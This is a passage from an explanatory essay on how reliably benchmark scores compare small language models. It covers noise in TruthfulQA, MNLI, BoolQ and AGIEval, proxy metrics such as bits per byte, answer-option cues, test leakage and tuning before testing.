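The average of the knowledge tests had a ratio of only 1.61 at 7B, lower than BoolQ's. A single odd checkpoint, perhaps with an incomplete evaluation, probably accounts for most of the noise in that average. The reported noise (0.049) is about twice that of any single knowledge test in the list, but an average of the same tests at every checkpoint can't be relatively noisier than its noisiest test. Heineman and colleagues also repeatedly drew five of the 30 checkpoints at random to see how well five would estimate the noise. For the knowledge average, the estimate was far off in 17% of draws, which is how often a draw of five would include one particular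 checkpoint. The same average had ratios of 17.70 at 1.5B and 9.82 at 13B, so the 1.61 is a poor guide to what averaging does.

Their more general advice about averages still holds. HellaSwag by itself had a higher ratio than the average of nine standard tests at all four model sizes they examined, and they recommend comparing models on individual tests with high ratios when an average has a low one. The tests with high ratios vary with model size. SocialIQA's ratio fell from 8.73 at 1.5B to 1.95 at 32B, while the ratio for a 500-question mathematics test rose from 0.91 at 1.5B to 4.45 at 7B.

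### How a probability score can improve while accuracy stays at chance

Accuracy rises only when the correct option overtakes all the others. The table shows an invented model at four checkpoints on a cloze-format question about what Earth's core is mostly made of. Its highest-scoring wrong answer is "magma" at every checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Probability of "iron" | Probability of "magma" | Scored as | Bits per byte |
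|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.010 | wrong | 2.24 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.030 | wrong | 1.66 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.050 | wrong | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.060 | right | 0.91 |

At checkpoint 3, the probability of "iron" is 0.040. That is 4.64 bits (−log₂ 0.040), or 1.16 bits for each of the word's four bytes. Between the first and third checkpoints, the model becomes twenty times more likely to produce the right answer and most of the gap between "iron" and "magma" closes, but accuracy stays at zero.

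A test repeats this over thousands of questions. If most questions are at the stage of checkpoints 1 to 3, the model's accuracy depends on the few where two options are nearly tied, and small random changes keep flipping those. Every question contributes to bits per byte at every checkpoint, and the score changes smoothly, so a small random change in the network moves it only a little. Both effects raise the signal-to-noise ratio. The gain can be very large on GSM8K and other tests that small models almost never pass. For one mathematics test, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6.

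### When a better probability is not a better answer

Bits per byte has the same weakness as the answer probability that the Oslo study preferred, because both ignore the wrong options. If the model at checkpoint 3 had given "magma" a probability of 0.200, bits per byte would still be 1.16, even though "magma" would be five times as likely as "iron", the same ratio as at checkpoint 1.

Heineman and colleagues' formula for decision accuracy applies the same measure to both model sizes, so the 88.0% reported for AGIEval measures how well the small models' bits per byte predicted the large models' bits per byte. The reported decision accuracies do not show whether the small models' bits per byte also predict the large models' accuracy, which a team needs to know if it wants the larger model to answer more exam questions correctly.

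The probabilities that small models assign to correct answers carry information about accuracy at larger scale. Magnusson and colleagues ranked small models by these probabilities and compared the ranking with the 1B models' accuracy. This worked better than ranking by small-scale accuracy on five of the ten tests, and was usually no worse on the rest. On two code-writing tests, decision accuracy rose from chance to about 80%.

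Other results in the same study support the objection. The total probability of all the options, right and wrong, predicted about as well as the probability of the right one. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect how much text on the test's subject a model has seen. That is useful for choosing a text collection, but it doesn't show that the model can already tell right answers from wrong ones. Once the small models were within a factor of ten of the target computation, accuracy became a better predictor than raw probabilities. On two mathematics tests, the small models' probabilities predicted nothing about the 1B models' accuracy, although they predicted the 1B models' probabilities with over 80% decision accuracy. The 1B models may simply have been too weak at mathematics for their accuracy to rank them meaningfully. The researchers leave open whether it is justified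 to predict the 1B models' probabilities instead of their accuracy.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found a more successful small-scale measure on the same 25 collections, again with the 1B models' accuracy as the target. They gave each small model worked solutions written by a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and counted how often the next token was among the small model's five most probable ones, giving more weight to common tokens. With models of a few million parameters, this measure ordered over 85% of the pairs of collections correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the target computation. Ranking by accuracy needed more than a tenth of the target computation to do as well. They picked this measure from 80 after seeing how each performed, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new collections. A different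 combination of such measures worked best for comparing 18 finished reasoning models of very different sizes. Its rank correlation with test results was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text.

Such a score could indicate whether A or B is the more promising choice for a bigger run. But lower bits per byte for B on AGIEval would not show that B answers exam questions better at 7B.

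### More questions, fewer subjects and averaged checkpoints

Heineman and colleagues also drew random subsets of six tests to see how much adding questions helps. Every test improved up to about 1,000 questions, but some improved little after that. AutoBencher, a set of about 33,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, leveled off at around 2,000. A random 1,000 questions from ARC-Easy predicted the order of the 1B models better than all of MMLU, which has more than ten times as many, and 300 ARC-Easy questions gave a less noisy score than all of AutoBencher.

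We should expect this if much of the noise comes from differences between checkpoints or runs, which extra questions don't reduce. But the result doesn't mean that 300 questions are enough. The noise here is how much scores move on a fixed set of questions, so it leaves out the uncertainty about scores on other questions of the same kind, which alone is two to three points for a 300-question test.

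Dropping whole subjects can improve a benchmark. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and added them one at a time, best first. The top 16 together had a higher ratio than the full test, and their decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher. On AutoBencher, six subjects had a decision accuracy 5 points higher than the full set.

They suspect that the noisy subjects are badly made. Earlier work had found 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, and 10 of those are among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven, and an overlap of ten or more about 8% of the time, so the link is suggestive at best. The selection was also judged on the same family of models used to make it. A team that filters its tests this way should check the result on models not used in the filtering. Madaan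 and colleagues dropped individual questions on a similar principle, found only modest gains, and advised against the practice.

Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints takes even less compute. When 60M models were used to predict the order of 1B models in bits per byte, averaging the last five checkpoints at both sizes raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% on the 30-test average and from 92.4% to 94.0% on HellaSwag. It made little difference to decision accuracy on the tests near chance, which went from 57.4% to 57.7% on AGIEval and from 50.4% to 49.3% on BoolQ. Averaging removes some of the noise, but these tests apparently had little signal to recover.

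Averaging also helps predict which of two runs would have won if both are stopped early. At almost any stopping point, a running average of the scores so far agreed with the final order more often than the latest checkpoint's scores did. Forecasting the final scores is harder. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of Olmo 3 7B and predicted its accuracy at step 1.4 million on ten tests. Their best method missed by 2.4 points on average and by 3.7 on BoolQ, and forecasts from loss missed by 5.9 on average. Two models' forecasts may err in the same direction, so that the errors partly cancel in a comparison, but errors this large are as large as most of the gaps between A and B.

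### MNLI and TruthfulQA

Neither the DataDecide suite nor Heineman and colleagues' 30 tests include MNLI or TruthfulQA. The closest evidence comes from teams that built models for other languages and checked their own tests. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) reports that developers tracked a small Hindi model's scores on ten tests throughout training. They kept HellaSwag, ARC, MMLU and three others, whose scores rose steadily. They dropped TruthfulQA and IndicXNLI, an Indian-language test of the same kind as MNLI, because the scores were too volatile or hardly followed the model's progress.

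Corrêa and colleagues did the same for Portuguese with checkpoints of SmolLM3, a 3B model trained on 11.5 trillion tokens. Scores on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another were among the most volatile. On some of the tests, the model needed between 755 billion and more than a trillion training tokens to score 5% above the baseline. The model had seen little Portuguese, so scores on an English test should rise sooner, but training of experimental 7B models often stops at a few hundred billion tokens, as it did in the seed study.

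### Reversals that are not noise

A real lead at small scale can reverse as models grow, because one option may improve faster than another. Magnusson and colleagues saw many such reversals among their 25 collections but could not always separate them from noise. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports a clearer case. When text is scarce, developers show it to the model several times. For a 35M model trained on text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24. For an 80M model, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss by 0.139 nats (natural-log units), a large difference. More test questions or seeds at 35M would only have increased confidence in 36 repetitions, the worse choice at 80M.

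Training settings can reverse a ranking even between models of the same size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained 125M-parameter models on a well-known web collection and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. At one learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, the original collection gave lower loss and a better average score on five tests. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version gave better results on both measures. They repeated each run with three seeds. Comparing two datasets under the same settings can therefore be unfair, because each may need its own.

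Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate far below the usual one. Across 23 data recipes, the ranking of 125M models trained this way had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the ranking of 1B models whose settings had been tuned for each recipe. The usual learning rate produced many large disagreements. Because the models are ranked by loss on a fixed body of text, the result shows which data makes a model better at predicting that text, but not which model will score higher on AGIEval.

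Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found a similar problem with choices about the network. They trained models of several sizes with randomly chosen settings. Only 7.9% of the settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Small models are easy to tune badly, and a comparison between two badly tuned models can go either way. When the researchers tried at least a few hundred settings per size, losses followed a regular curve even among very small models. Models should be much less sensitive to these settings at 7B, so this objection applies less to A and B than to the miniature models that teams often use first.

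Lourie and colleagues rely on loss because test scores scale less predictably. Their earlier work found that as few as 39% of tests scale predictably. They also cite evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities when trained on the same text, though this doesn't hold when the text differs. *ArchSpace* (2026) suggests that small gaps in loss don't reliably predict benchmark scores even when the text is the same. It trained 1B models with different learning rates and batch sizes, and all the final losses were within 1% of the lowest, but the run with the lowest loss did not have the highest benchmark score. Benchmark noise could explain that, or loss may be too coarse to rank nearly equal models.

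The right small-scale evidence depends on how A and B differ. If they differ in network design, the team can tune both and compare their losses on held-out text. If they differ in training text, a lower loss may only mean that the model's training text resembles the held-out sample. In that case, the team needs test questions that models of this size can answer, such as those in HellaSwag or ARC-Easy, before it commits to a larger run.

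## Whether a dependable gap is a gap in capability

If B's lead holds up on new questions, in new training runs and with other prompts, the team can trust that B scores higher on these tests. But the team wants a model that reads and reasons better, and a test score can rise for other reasons.

### When imitating people lowers the score

Lin, Hilton and Evans built *TruthfulQA* around imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are common in human writing. They asked several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, which is true but doesn't answer the question. The answer from the largest, with 175 billion parameters, was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

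When TruthfulQA was published in 2021, the largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. On the multiple-choice version, a model with 6 billion parameters did 12% worse than one with 125 million, and no model clearly beat guessing. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same form but involved no popular misconception, which supports the explanation that they did worse on the test by imitating popular misconceptions. The way the questions were chosen also works against any model resembling GPT-3. Lin and colleagues tried draft questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437 of the final 817. A score near chance on this test can therefore come from a model that knows little, or from one that knows a lot and repeats popular errors.

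In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 43.6% zero-shot and its predecessor Gopher scored 29.5%, a gap of about six standard errors. Training them took about the same amount of computation, but Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and learned from over four times as much text. Chinchilla also predicts human text better, so its higher score is evidence against the explanation that models score lower because they imitate human text better. It is weaker evidence against the observation that larger models score lower, because Chinchilla is the smaller model.

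Newer base models show both patterns. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared the scores of 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, HellaSwag scores rose with model size, while TruthfulQA scores first fell and then rose. The turning point was 0.12 billion parameters in one family and 7 billion in another. Between the 1B and 7B OLMo models, HellaSwag rose by 13.9 points while TruthfulQA stayed at 31.1%. The turning points are uncertain because a TruthfulQA score in that range has a standard error of about 1.6 points. For the Pythia family, the interval for the turning point runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, and its upper end is larger than the family's largest model.

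So at 7B, a higher TruthfulQA score could go with either more or less general ability. The table compares base models of 6 to 9 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, using figures from *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025).

| Base model | TriviaQA (%) | TruthfulQA MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.0 | 29.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 62.6 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 | 28.3 |
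| Yi 1.5 9B | 54.5 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 49.6 | 29.7 |
| Falcon3 7B | 11.1 | 37.2 |

TruthfulQA and TriviaQA rank 14 of the 21 pairs of models in opposite orders. Falcon3's TriviaQA score is so low that its answers may have been in the wrong form, but without Falcon3 the order is still reversed for 9 of the remaining 15 pairs. Qwen2.5 leads Llama 3.1 by 11 points on TruthfulQA but trails it by 11 on TriviaQA. The TruthfulQA gap is dependable, because it is far larger than question sampling can explain, but it doesn't show that Qwen2.5 knows more facts.

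Among models tuned for conversation, TruthfulQA scores do rise with general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) standardized many models' scores on twelve ordinary tests and combined them using the weights that best separated the models. This combined score had a correlation of 0.81 with scores on TruthfulQA's MC1 questions. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the test's creators, partly agrees. It reports that scores now seem to rise with size even for base models, though chat models score well above base models of similar general ability. It attributes scores to both background knowledge and an inclination to tell the truth, which it says comes largely from tuning.

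### Answering TruthfulQA without the question

Evaluators often show a model all the MC1 options at once, which can let it find the answer without knowing the relevant fact. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about. Three options mention drugs and the fourth mentions the loss of childhood innocence, so a test-taker who has never heard the song can answer correctly by picking the odd one out. On a sample of 256 questions, picking the odd one out is right 73% of the time, compared with about 22% for guessing.

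A model can use the trick only if it sees the options together, and it doesn't in the original scoring by answer text. If the team scored A and B by answer text, the trick can't explain B's lead.

The revised version of January 2025 pairs each right answer with one wrong answer of similar form. Its creators found that models performed similarly on the old and new versions, and concluded that models had not exploited the trick much. They also note that nearly all models score higher on the new version, although the clues in its extra options should have made the old version easier. This second argument is weak because guessing alone gets 50% on the new version.

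The new version has clues of its own. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answer text, such as its length and the number of negative words. Without seeing the questions, the classifier correctly labeled 68.9% of held-out answers as true or false. Most of this came from negation, because the right answer to a question about a popular misconception is often a denial. Without the count of negative words, accuracy fell to 62.5%.

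Namjoo and colleagues' classifier learned the pattern from labeled answers, which A and B never had. A base model could benefit from it only if it happened to favor denials, much as a preference for "yes" raises a BoolQ score. A small preference of this kind could produce B's lead of about 20 questions on TruthfulQA.

A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question from the options alone because it knows the subject. For example, a model that sees only the statements about watermelon seeds can choose the right one if it knows some biology. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, therefore counts a question as flawed only if models can answer it from the options and also fail to work out what the question was. Namjoo and colleagues cite a result in which a 4B model reached 83% on the new version after training on the options alone, but some of that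 score probably reflects knowledge.

They also removed the question pairs that most reinforced the pattern, until the six features were barely better than guessing, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. This cleaner test is even worse at detecting a small gap, because the minimum detectable difference for two models that answer independently near 50% rises from 7 points to about 9.

### MNLI and BoolQ: recognizing the task

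A model can fail MNLI because it can't judge whether one sentence follows from another, or because it doesn't infer from the prompt that this is the task. Solved examples in the prompt and tuning help separate these causes. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* reports scores for the base versions of Llama 2 with and without solved examples, and for the same models after tuning on 20,000 examples from 37 tasks, including MNLI and BoolQ.

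| Test and model | Base, zero-shot (%) | Base, solved examples (%) | Tuned, zero-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched, 7B | 31.5 | 41.8 | 63.6 |
| MNLI matched, 13B | 32.1 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| BoolQ, 7B | 39.8 | 59.4 | 78.9 |
| BoolQ, 13B | 41.8 | 65.1 | 82.3 |

On MNLI, the two base models differ by 0.6 points zero-shot, and both are below chance. After tuning, the larger one leads by 10 points. The zero-shot scores did not reflect this difference, so A's 34.0% and B's 35.5% are very weak evidence of how well either model could judge entailment.

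On BoolQ, most of the gain from tuning seems to come from answering in the expected form. The models in this study wrote free-form answers, and a program checked how closely the text resembled the right answer, so a rambling reply could count as wrong. When Wei and colleagues instead compared the probabilities of the answer texts, the same 7B base model scored 77.7% with no examples and no tuning, almost as high as the tuned model in this study.

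The MNLI result is less clear. Tuning the 7B model on many kinds of task, but on no entailment task, raised its score by about 13 points to 44.7%, and solved examples raised it by about 10 points to 41.8%. Neither teaches much about entailment, so these gains probably come mainly from the model better recognizing what task the prompt sets. The tuning that included MNLI and similar tasks added about 20 points more. That gain could be new skill, or skill from pretraining that the model had not been able to express, and the scores don't show which.

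Some of the added points may not reflect skill in judging entailment. Crowd workers asked to write a contradicting sentence often just added a negative word, so the second sentence alone gives clues to the label. On a similar dataset, SNLI, models that saw only the second sentence scored about 67%, compared with a third for guessing. Namjoo and colleagues' six features also separate MNLI's labels, with an AUC of 0.641. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random item of one label above a random item of another, so 0.5 means guessing. BoolQ's AUC is only 0.525, although its excess of "yes" answers is a clue that these features don't capture.

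Unlike a base model tested zero-shot, a tuned model has learned from thousands of labeled MNLI examples. This tuning helps it show what it can do but also teaches it the test's shortcuts.

### What the AGIEval questions demand

AGIEval's average covers eight parts that require quite different skills.

| Part | Questions | What a right answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Civil-service logic puzzles | 651 | deciding what follows from a short text |
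| LSAT logical reasoning | 510 | finding the assumption or flaw in an argument |
| LSAT reading | 269 | understanding a long passage |
| Algebra word problems | 254 | several steps of calculation |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 230 | combining rules, for example about who can sit next to whom |
| SAT mathematics | 220 | calculation and algebra |
| SAT English | 206 | understanding a passage |
| SAT English without passages | 206 | guessing from the question and options |

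Under likelihood scoring, the model can't write out any steps, so a 7B base model will probably score near chance on most of the analytical puzzles and on all but the easiest mathematics. It is most likely to beat chance on the two reading parts, where the prompt contains the information needed to answer.

Those two parts have 475 questions, or 19% of the test. Suppose B reads better than A and both guess on everything else. B's one-point lead on the whole test would then be a 5.4-point lead on the reading parts. That is nearly twice its standard error, while the one-point lead, diluted by guesses, is smaller than its own. But the team would have to choose the reading parts before seeing any scores, because one of eight parts will often show a gap of that size by luck.

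The SAT questions without passages are a useful control because a model can't answer them by reading the passage. If B's lead is as large on these questions as on the same questions with passages, the lead comes from something else, such as the wording of the options or memory of the exam.

### Leaked test questions

All four tests have been public for years, so web text used for pretraining may contain their questions with the answers. Old exam questions also appear on study websites, which affects AGIEval most. BoolQ's passages come from Wikipedia, which most pretraining mixtures include, but this matters less because the prompt supplies the passage.

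Very little leakage can produce a small gap. A model that guesses on AGIEval would get 22.5% of questions right, so each question it has memorized adds about 0.78 right answers on average. If B had memorized 33 more questions than A, or 1.3% of the test, this would account for its whole lead. On TruthfulQA, 26 more would be enough.

The risk is greatest if A and B differ in their training text, since only one model's text may contain a copy of the test. If they differ only in network design, both trained on the same leaked questions, though one may have memorized them better. The team can search its own training text for long word sequences from the tests and compare the models on the questions the search doesn't find. Outsiders usually can't, and the Llama 2 study above lists possible exposure to the tests as a limitation because Meta has not published the training text.

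### Tuning every model before the test

Some pretraining text resembles a test more closely than the rest, even if it contains none of the test questions. A model trained on more of this text will do better zero-shot without necessarily being more capable. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, 2026) tried to remove this advantage by giving every model the same preparation for each test.

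The study used 61 base and tuned models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and 24 tests that each have at least 1,000 training examples. The tests include MNLI and BoolQ but not TruthfulQA or AGIEval. The study scored every model zero-shot, tuned it separately for each test with five passes over the training examples, and then scored it again. For each model and test, it tried three learning rates and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions. This produced 1,464 tuned models.

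They measured how well each pair of tests agreed on the ranking of the models. Zero-shot, the average Kendall's tau was 0.52, so two tests put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After tuning, the average tau was 0.76, or 88% of model pairs, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. The July 2025 preprint of the study reported similar averages, 0.51 and 0.74.

They also compared the test rankings with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, which they expressed in bits per byte. They measured it on encyclopedia articles, forum posts and scientific preprints from 2025, after all the models had been released. The table shows the average tau over the three collections.

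| Test | Perplexity and test score, both before tuning | Both after tuning | Perplexity before tuning, test score after (base models only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BoolQ | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| All 24 tests | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Base models with lower perplexity on ordinary text before tuning usually also did better on MNLI and BoolQ after tuning. Perplexity was measured before the tuning, so the tuning can't have created this agreement. The zero-shot MNLI ranking, however, agreed only weakly with perplexity. Some of the disagreement comes from the tuned models in that ranking, whose perplexity is a poorer guide (0.51 on average in the last comparison).

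The largest model in the study has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, whereas A and B are both 7B models. Big models tend to beat small ones on any test once they have learned the task, and that alone produces high agreement. The results don't show that tuning would rank two 7B models correctly if their true difference were small.

### The case for testing without tuning

A zero-shot score describes what a model does as it stands, so it doesn't depend on any decisions about tuning. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt themselves reserve it for judging whether a model is ready to use. It also takes so little compute that it can be repeated at every checkpoint.

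The choice of tuning method can change a model's score a great deal. In the study that tuned Llama 2, Mistral 7B scored only 37.2% on MNLI after one kind of tuning and 82.6% after another, which trained it to write its own examples before answering. The researchers noticed that Mistral tended to add extra text to its answers, which made them hard to score. Anyone comparing two tuned models has to check that the tuning suited both.

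Like tuned scores, zero-shot scores depend on the tester's decisions, and the choice of prompt and scoring rule can move a base model's score by more than 10 points. Almost everyone who pretrains a model plans to tune it, so its performance after tuning is closer to what they want to know. For MNLI and BoolQ, comparing tuned models gives better evidence about a difference in capability. Tuning is a poor choice for multiple-choice TruthfulQA because it would teach the models to look for denials, and AGIEval has no training set of its own.

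Tuning would also move A's and B's scores away from chance. By the earlier formula for guessing, and assuming equally hard questions, an MNLI question provides about 60 times as much information about a model scoring 64% as about one scoring 35.5%. But tuning adds noise. Three tuning runs of Llama 2 13B with different seeds scored 74.3%, 74.9% and 72.6% on MNLI, a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With that much noise, the team would need about ten tuning runs of each model to detect a gap of 1.5 points. One such run took about eight hours on a single GPU, so ten runs per model are feasible, whereas ten pretraining runs usually are not. Repeated tuning would show which of these two networks is better after tuning, but it would not measure the variation between pretraining runs.
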